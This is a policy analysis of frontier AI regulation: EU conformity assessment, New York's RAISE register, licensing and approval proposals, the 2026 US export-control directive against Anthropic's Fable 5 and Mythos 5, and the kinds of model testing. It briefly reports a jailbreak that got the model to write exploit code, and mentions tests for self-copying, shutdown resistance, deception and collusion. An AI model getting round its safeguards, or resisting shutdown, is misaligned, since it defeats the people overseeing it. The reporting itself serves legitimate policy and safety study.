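A developer can release a general-purpose model in the EU without permission, even if the model carries systemic risk. The AI Act requires a check before sale only for "high-risk" systems. These include tools that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. A recruitment tool built on a language model is usually high-risk, though the language model by itself is not.

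The provider of such a system must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, without needing any authority's approval. Certain biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, chiefly where the provider has not fully applied harmonised European standards. Many products that already required outside certification also need one. If the notified body refuses a certificate, the provider can't sell the system.

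These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The deadline moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems with the listed uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Under the Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus, the Commission would also test some high-risk systems before sale, acting through the AI Office, or appoint notified bodies to do so. This would apply only if the same company made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, and if the system already needed third-party assessment. A frontier developer selling its own biometric tool might therefore need a certificate from the Commission for the tool, but not for the model.

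### New York's register

New York's law at first resembles a licensing rule. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. These developers must also pay their share of the cost of administering the law.

The statement is about the company, though, and gives the developer's names and addresses, its owners and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or did so in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company lists only holders of 50 percent or more. The section doesn't require test results or a description of safeguards. The responsible office can prescribe the form and require further information, but the section gives it no power to reject a developer because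 its model is dangerous.

New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and developers must register by January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the portal belongs to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Each developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially.

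Chip Dispatch links the portal to fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The disclosure section has its own, much smaller penalty for failing to file, which is $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid costs. A developer that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue that makes it a large developer. The state can add other penalties under the act. Even so, the register is useful mainly because officials will know which companies to call and who owns them.

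### The case for licensing developers

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. He also called for safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself, and for independent audits.

Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an influential academic argument for regulating frontier models. It identifies three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, during training or even after release. Developers struggle to make a released model reliably safe because users find ways around its safeguards. Capabilities also spread quickly once someone steals, copies or publishes a model. The paper therefore proposed safety standards, along with registration and reporting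 so that governments can see what developers are doing. Its options for making developers comply included licensing and a supervisory authority that could penalise breaches.

Licensing has an advantage over penalties when the harm is large and permanent. A company can't pay compensation for a pandemic, and a fine does little to deter one that wrongly believes its model is safe. A licence lets someone else check that belief in advance. But a licence required only at release comes too late if thieves have already copied the model, so the proliferation problem is a reason for licensing to cover security during training too.

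Critics suspected that licensing would mostly protect the companies asking for it. Several of Anderljung's co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses rather than the development of models.

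A high coverage threshold addresses part of this objection, since a start-up that trains nothing near the frontier would need no licence. It does less to limit the industry's influence over the standards. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax worked with universities and state bodies to draft the Chinese standard that they are tested against. Hundreds of services are on the list, so the standard doesn't seem to have kept competitors out. A licensing authority would still need its own technical staff to avoid depending on the industry to write its standards.

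Incumbents don't always want licences, either. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

### Approving models like drugs

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his work on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell examined the other main option, "approval regulation", in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under their definition, a company must run a minimum set of experiments, and the government decides, at least partly on the results, whether to let it sell the product. American drug companies, for example, test a new drug in stages, usually from small safety trials to large trials of whether it works, before the FDA decides whether to approve it. Because the company has to prove its case, it has a reason to pay for good evidence.

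Carpenter and Ezell found several places where AI fits this system badly. A drug is a defined substance with a stated use. But developers keep updating models, and customers fine-tune them or connect them to new tools, so it is hard to say which version the authority has approved. China partly avoids this difficulty by reviewing services, but then relies on providers to reassess their updates.

Drug-style approval also fits AI poorly because nobody can give a well-founded probability that a new model will contribute to a catastrophe, whereas a drug trial can estimate how often a side effect occurs. A small trial may not contain the risk, because harm can spread well beyond the people who chose to use the product. Responsibility is also divided among the developer, the companies that adapt the model and those that deploy it.

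The tests are weak, which is probably the best reason not to copy drug approval outright. A certificate based on a poor test could be worse than none if customers and officials relied on it. Carpenter and Ezell propose learning from other forms of regulation and improving evaluation methods first. That is sensible, but most governments aren't collecting the evidence they would need. Of the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, they found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. In the meantime, instead of proof of safety, an authority could require a developer to show that it had run the best available tests and secured the model against theft, and refuse permission if it had not.

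Delay is easier to manage if the threshold is high, because fewer models need review. By Epoch AI's projections, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover fewer models in 2026 than the around fifty new drugs the FDA approves each year, but perhaps not by 2030. The length of each review matters more than the number of reviews. Developers replace their leading models within months, so a model would be out of date before a year-long review ended. A fixed deadline would limit the wait, but if models were approved automatically when the deadline passed, an understaffed authority would let some through unexamined.

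Models are hardest to regulate when anyone can download their weights, the numerical parameters that make them work. An authority that approves an ordinary service can later withdraw the approval and order the company to switch it off, but it can't recall files that thousands of people have copied, and those people can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Only a refusal before release can prevent this, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence for open release than for access through a company's own servers. A mistaken refusal also does harm, because researchers and small businesses depend on open models. And a national authority has little control over weights published abroad. It can regulate the companies that build services on them, as China does through its filing system, but not a person running the model on a private computer.

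### Proposals that would require permission

In 2023, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing system run by an independent body. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would forbid developers to deploy an advanced AI system without taking part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to take the tests and hand over information but would not have to pass, so the requirement is weaker than approval.

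In New York, supporters of a second RAISE Act want to go further than the register. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for more official scrutiny of model development, independent audits licensed by the state, and possible limits on AI companies' computing resources. The state licence would apply to the audits, but a limit on computing power could stop a model before it finished training, which neither China's filing nor the EU's conformity assessment is designed to do.

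India tried a permission rule and abandoned it within two weeks. On March 1, 2024, its technology ministry told platforms in an advisory to get the government's explicit permission before making "under-testing" or unreliable AI models available to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected strongly, and the minister responsible said the advisory was aimed at large platforms. On March 15, the ministry replaced the permission requirement with a request for warning labels. It had not defined an unreliable model or set up a procedure for judging one, so the episode is better evidence against vague drafting than against approval requirements in general.

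Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding provider duties that Schwab and colleagues found. Neither country hosts a frontier developer, so both must deal with models from companies that they "cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it. Such a country can still require permission before a model enters its market. If it refuses permission, the developer loses those customers but can release the same model elsewhere.

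## Is US federal review of new models voluntary?

The United States has no federal licence for frontier models, and no federal statute requires developers to show the government a new model before release. Yet in June 2026 an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models three days after launching them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its next model at the government's request. Critics on the left and the right call the result a licensing system, while the administration denies that it approves releases.

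### Testing by agreement

In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos to a handful of partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. Both companies chose the members themselves, often including large business customers, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews.

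The federal government has examined new models mainly by agreement with their developers. These agreements are with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026.

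These agreements let government evaluators test a model before and after its release, in classified facilities if necessary. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what someone who bypassed the safeguards could do with the model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models. The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay a release.

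After Mythos, the White House considered going further. Kevin Hassett's remark about releasing models once they were "proven safe" sounded like mandatory review, but the draft order that followed was probably milder. It "called on" developers to share their most capable models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), which suggests that participation would still have been voluntary. President Trump cancelled the signing at the last minute in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

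The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model, but some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The order, which Trump signed on June 2, applies to "covered frontier models". It defines them by their ability in cybersecurity and hacking, with no compute or revenue threshold. Agencies measure that ability with a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold. Because the score is secret, a developer has to ask the government whether its model has passed, whereas it could calculate for itself whether it had passed a compute threshold such as 10^26 FLOP. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological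 weapon would fall outside the order.

The Federal Register text gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government can then choose those partners together to protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

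Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though summaries often describe them as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the model may then stay with those partners, so a developer could keep to the 30 days and still wait much longer before a general launch.

The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) share the design work. They only consult Commerce, through NIST, even though NIST's CAISI has done most of the government's published work on testing models. In July, the White House also launched a voluntary clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches.

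Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. That doesn't stop an agency from imposing a licence under another law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. The order also gives companies no right that they can enforce in court. A developer could still argue that an agency had exceeded its powers under a statute, but it couldn't sue the government for breaching section 3(c).

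The legal journal Just Security pointed out that the administration needed a new or existing law to authorize a permit system, and predicted that courts would quickly block an attempt without one. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department found an existing law to rely on.

### The June 12 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards. With those prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

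On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to privately tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. Anthropic had to obtain an individual licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

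American citizens could lawfully have kept using both models. But the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone, as it announced the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government's power to shut down a model this way therefore depends partly on the company's inability to verify nationality. A company that could verify it could have kept serving most of its American customers, although losing its other customers and part of its own staff would still have done it serious harm.

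Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic reported that several older and weaker models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. It argued that recalling models over such narrow flaws would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control agency, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but the government's case is difficult to assess because Lutnick's letter did not describe the evidence.

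Commerce withdrew the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained restricted until June 30, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Access returned the next day.

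Anthropic made commitments in return. In a letter seen by Reuters and cited by the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick links the decision to Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively. The commitments Anthropic lists include earlier government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, access to those models' safeguards, rapid notice of serious jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing safeguards), and computing power for government tests. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but refuses more harmless programming requests. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which further partners could use Mythos 5.

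### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal bases for the directive. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before used these powers to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

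The larger difficulty is that export controls apply only if a company exports something. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A Fable user receives neither, only answers to prompts, while the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. BIS itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software, without a transfer of technology or source code, is not an export.

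The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory with access could eventually acquire much of the technology through distillation, by training its own model on the answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, finds this unpersuasive and draws a comparison with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with great effort, but the regulations still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner as a deemed export.

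The essay also considers law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that particular answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. That would be a more natural reading of the rules, since the user does receive the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help make.

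Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may have nothing left to decide. The objections to the directive look strong, but a developer can benefit from them only by fighting the department in court while its product is off the market and competitors release new models.

### OpenAI's limited launch

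On the day Commerce partly restored access to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch but released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and Sam Altman called it "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to Axios.

No public order required OpenAI to wait. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treated the delay as settling whether the government had singled out Anthropic or adopted an industry-wide policy, which the June 12 directive had left unclear. OpenAI presented the limited launch as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process, and complained that such reviews were not sustainable.

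In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could have early access to new frontier models. This would be a substantial change from the order, which provides for developers and the government to choose partners together. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases.

### A framework the public can't read

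The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed this on August 3 but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would begin using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials discussed the framework with staff from leading AI companies the next day.

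All that is known about the contents of the White House guidelines comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal article by Ramkumar (2026), reports that the guidelines ask for tests of closed American models whose hacking ability is state-of-the-art on benchmarks. In practice that probably means models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to submit their models, though the sources warned that companies and officials could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

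Open-weight models are exempt from the review. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, note that these models don't yet match the best American closed ones, which makes the exemption easier to defend for now. The exemption also protects small developers from a process designed for large companies. But it means the review doesn't cover the only kind of release that can't be reversed. If open models reach the level of capability that made officials worry about Mythos, the exemption will be hard to justify on security grounds.

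The secrecy has also drawn criticism. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition from the left and right that wants the text published, and reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large companies have read the rules, while smaller competitors have to guess what they are. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed in September that the framework was still unpublished. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, listed its unanswered questions in the online journal Lawfare. One was whether participating companies may still share their models with foreign governments.

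The government has reasons to keep some of this secret, since publishing the tests would help developers train for them and might show attackers what to look for. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but argues that the government could still publish the kinds of capability that trigger review and the standard of evidence it applies. That seems right, because a developer could then predict roughly when it would face review without learning the test questions.

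The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the related concern that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors because they don't depend on AI companies for funding. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. A hospital or bank that wants early access to a defensive tool currently has no public standard to meet.

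### What happens to a company that declines?

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". He makes a fuller case in an earlier Center for American Progress article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government's steps together create a licence, though no single step does, because the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The export controls on Anthropic turned each later request into an implicit threat. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

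Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict dangerous models. He objects that the current power has no public rules, so a president could use it to reward friends and punish enemies. In his hypothetical example, the administration names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee.

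*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion. It had already described the June order as an involuntary preapproval regime in practice, and it treats the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

The administration says that review is voluntary, as the order provides, and that the action against Anthropic responded to a specific danger. When a member of Congress asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler, who runs the export control agency, BIS, said the letter to Anthropic was not based on a phone call. But S&P Global reports that he also told the committee that BIS could restrict a model's distribution if its developer skipped the process in the order, and that the industry was now aware of this, which is close to what Conner alleges.

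The cost of refusal depends on what the government has asked for:

| Government action | Legal force | If the company declines |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI proposes testing a model | An agreement that the developer chooses to sign | No known penalty |
| The framework asks for up to 30 days' access | Not binding on developers | No penalty in the order, but Kessler has raised the possibility of export controls |
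| Officials request a limited launch | No public order | Unclear; OpenAI agreed |
| Commerce requires an export licence | Binding, on a disputed legal basis | Civil and criminal penalties |

Anthropic's case is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a developer refuses. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that, before issuing the directive, the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The administration also says Anthropic didn't take Amazon's findings seriously. If this account is right, Anthropic turned down an informal request and soon received a binding order.

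One case can't show that refusal caused the order. The jailbreak report gave the government a separate reason to act, and Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which had tried to label it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic also had not refused all review. By its own account, it had worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, but the government still issued the order.

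Industry executives told The Wall Street Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, especially if someone later discovered a safety problem. Review is therefore legally voluntary but very difficult to refuse for the few companies with the strongest closed models. It still seems to be voluntary in practice for a company such as Meta or a developer of open-weight models.

Even for OpenAI and Anthropic, the arrangement differs from a true licence because a developer that hears nothing from the government can release its model. Under China's filing procedure, it would have to wait. But applicants for an ordinary licence usually know the criteria and can appeal against a refusal, while American developers cannot count on either. Informal requests may also be spreading from releases to research. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to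 pause their cryptography research. The companies' joint statement of December 5 announced no pause.

### Bills in Congress

Members of both parties have questioned the use of private letters to make policy. On June 18, Rep. Liccardo's office asked Lutnick, in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), to explain what the directive meant for other AI developers. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies now came through letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

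The Remote Access Security Act, one of the pending bills, would let BIS regulate remote access to items already under export control. This would strengthen one of the weakest points in the legal case for the June directive, but it would not require developers to submit models for testing. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today, since Congress would not otherwise need to grant it.

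Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would do more to end voluntary review, because it would require developers to join a federal testing programme before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 combines transparency duties, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press. The AI Incident Reporting Act would instead require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident.

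None of these duties would by itself supply the safeguards Conner wants around a power to restrict models: mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. He regards the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. He wants the safeguards to apply whatever legal authority the government uses to restrict a model. Otherwise, Commerce could avoid a new law's careful procedures by sending another export control letter, and the law would achieve little.

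Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the current session ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The new majority can demand the unpublished framework without the president's consent. Changing the law is harder, because Trump would have to sign a bill that limited his own discretion, or two thirds of each house would have to override his veto.

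## Who tests the models, and what follows from a bad result?

Developers do most of the testing of their own models, and few governments have specified what should happen after a bad result. State institutes in the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada also test models, but they can't order a developer to change one. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and its AI Office can act on the results. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. A California bill from December 7, 2026 would put state-assigned evaluators inside the largest AI companies.

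### What each kind of test shows

A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers might give it a hundred hacking tasks on an isolated network and count how many it completes. A high score is good evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because someone with better tools or instructions might get the same model to complete more tasks.

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for ways to misuse a model or get around its safeguards. They tend to find specific faults, such as a prompt that makes the model explain how to produce a toxin. If they find none, the model may still have faults that they didn't have time to find.

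A human uplift test measures how much a model adds to what people could already do. Testers give one group the model and another group only ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare their work. Anthropic ran a small uplift trial in 2025 in which participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet. A capability test can't measure this difference, since much of the biology a model can explain is also in textbooks. But the scores were for written plans, and carrying out such a plan in a laboratory is much harder.

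A controllability test checks whether people can stop or override a system. Government agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales must use an assessment framework that covers resistance to shutdown, deception, collusion and self-preservation.

A safeguard test measures how well a model's refusals and filters withstand attempts to get past them. A model that knows a dangerous amount about viruses may still be reasonably safe to offer through a website if its safeguards hold. The result matters much less for an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove.

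Governance frameworks mention some of these tests far more often than others. Schwab and colleagues found human uplift testing only twice across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, in the EU's Code of Practice and in a 2024 document from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Controllability testing appears four times, three times in the New South Wales framework and once in India's guidelines. The most common term is "safety testing", with 21 mentions, but it can cover almost any check on whether a system endangers people, property or the environment. Uplift trials give the most direct evidence on whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, but they are slow and need many participants, which may be why so few governments ask for them.

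### Tests and audits

A test produces new evidence about a model, while an audit checks an existing claim. If a developer's safety framework promises a test of biological knowledge before every release, for example, a tester would measure what the model knows about biology. An auditor would check the company's records to see whether it ran the test before the release.

A company can pass an audit while selling a dangerous model if its framework is weak, and it can fail with a harmless model because it skipped a step. Schwab and colleagues group certification, accreditation and conformity assessment with audits because each checks a claim, the person making it or the person assessing it.

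Writers on AI policy often confuse testing a model with auditing the company that makes it. CSIS lists the Illinois audit among mandatory third-party evaluations of models, but under the Illinois act the auditor checks whether the company followed its own procedures. An annual audit of this kind is useful for catching a company that breaks its promises, but it doesn't independently assess how dangerous the model is.

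### Few provisions bind, and few say what passing means

Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Ninety allow self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions are in both groups because they allow either.

Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. The other 130 are in guidance, strategies and bills that have not passed. Two of the six require no evaluation, and two apply to the model's developer, one in the EU and one in South Korea. The last two are the European Commission's assessment, before sale, of certain systems built on general-purpose models, and a Brazilian rule that requires audits of the impact assessments for AI used in courts.

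Most of the provisions name a test without saying which benchmark to use or what score counts as a failure. China's filing standard is an exception because it sets numerical pass marks. Without a pass mark, a developer can run every test a framework names, get alarming results and still comply with the instruction to test.

This vagueness is understandable, because nobody knows what score on a hacking benchmark makes a model too dangerous to release, and a number written into law in 2024 would probably be useless by now. But a framework could require the developer to commit to a threshold before it sees the results, which would make a bad score harder to explain away.

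Governments have been quicker to set up institutions than to impose duties. Twenty-three of the provisions create safety institutes, testing programmes or toolkits but do not require any evaluation. The World Internet Conference found a similar pattern in its own sample of 24 countries. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance.

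### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Where | Who tests or checks | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty on developers | EU, South Korea | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | In the EU, the AI Office can require changes or impose fines; in Korea, the science ministry enforces the law |
| State testing by agreement | UK, Japan, Canada | A government body | Advice or a published finding, but no order to the developer |
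| Published methods | Singapore, India | Anyone who chooses to use them | No set consequence |
| Mandatory audit | Illinois, from 2028 | An independent auditor | The attorney general can seek penalties if the company broke the law |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming), but doesn't require them to involve anyone from outside. According to CSIS, the Code of Practice directs signatories to use external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they can't find adequate experts.

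Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, since a minor update may not need a full outside review and qualified evaluators are scarce. But they depend a good deal on the developer's own judgement. A company has to decide how similar its new model is to the old one, and it may do so before any outsider has tested the new one for abilities the old one lacked.

The EU stands out most for what can happen after a model is tested. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require the developer to reduce a risk. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have an evaluation body, but the AI Office is the only one that can act on its findings. It is still unknown how readily it will use these powers.

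Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, yet their detailed count includes Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as one. The discrepancy may arise because Article 30 only requires companies that offer high-impact AI to make an effort to obtain verification or certification beforehand, which is weaker than a duty to test. Korea places a firmer duty on operators of systems covered by its 10^26 FLOP rule, who must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. That would be hard to do without testing, but the act does not name any catastrophic risks to test for, such as biological weapons or loss of control.

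### State institutes without powers

The UK's AISI probably has more experience testing frontier models than any other government body outside the United States. It runs capability tests, red-teaming, uplift studies and safeguard tests. But companies choose which models to submit, and AISI has no statutory mandate. If it finds that a model can help someone break into a power grid, it can tell the developer and publish the finding, but it can't delay the release.

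Voluntary access has worked better than this description suggests. Developers have given AISI models before release, presumably because they want its expertise and because refusing a government looks bad. The arrangement would be weakest if a developer had reasons to hide a model AISI wanted to test, or if the two disagreed about a result shortly before launch. CAISI, the American counterpart, also tests by agreement, but the Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it was willing to use export controls against a developer.

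Japan uses government purchasing to enforce some checks. Under a 2026 guideline, suppliers of generative AI to the government must pass checks before release and again after a major update. Companies that don't sell to the government can ignore the guideline. A Japanese expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so the absence of legal penalties may matter less in Japan than in Britain.

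Canada plans to expand its safety institute, and its national research council recently advertised for someone to evaluate frontier models. The Canadian expert in the study didn't expect a general AI law to follow, and noted that the country's voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers haven't signed it.

Australia and the United Arab Emirates rely on authorities that already had power over AI developers' customers. The New South Wales framework binds state agencies that want to use AI, and the UAE's central bank expects banks to have outside experts review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. A developer may have to satisfy these customers, but only for the product it sells them.

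### Methods that anyone can use

Singapore has published some of the most practical testing guidance, including the AI Verify framework and a 2026 starter kit for applications built on language models. These cover red-teaming, data integrity and resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. None of the guidance is binding. The only firm commitment Schwab and colleagues found in Singapore is the government's pledge, in its 2023 strategy, to test frontier models.

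India's 2025 guidelines describe how to manage risks throughout an AI system's life. The country's cybersecurity agency has issued advice on attackers' use of AI to exploit software flaws. A committee on AI in finance has proposed red-teaming and independent audits, but its proposals are not rules.

Published testing methods help a small company that wants to test its product but doesn't know how. They also make results easier to compare, because companies that use the same test can't each choose the one their own model does best on. They don't make a developer run tests if it would prefer not to know the results.

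### How California and New York dropped outside evaluators

New York's RAISE Act originally required third-party evaluation. The requirement met fierce opposition, according to CSIS, and legislators removed it before the governor signed the act. California's SB 53 initially had no such requirement; legislators added one in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the California law to lobbying by the technology industry.

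Both final laws require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, so a company can comply by stating that it used none. The disclosure still lets customers and journalists see which developers avoid outside scrutiny, which is useful only if they care.

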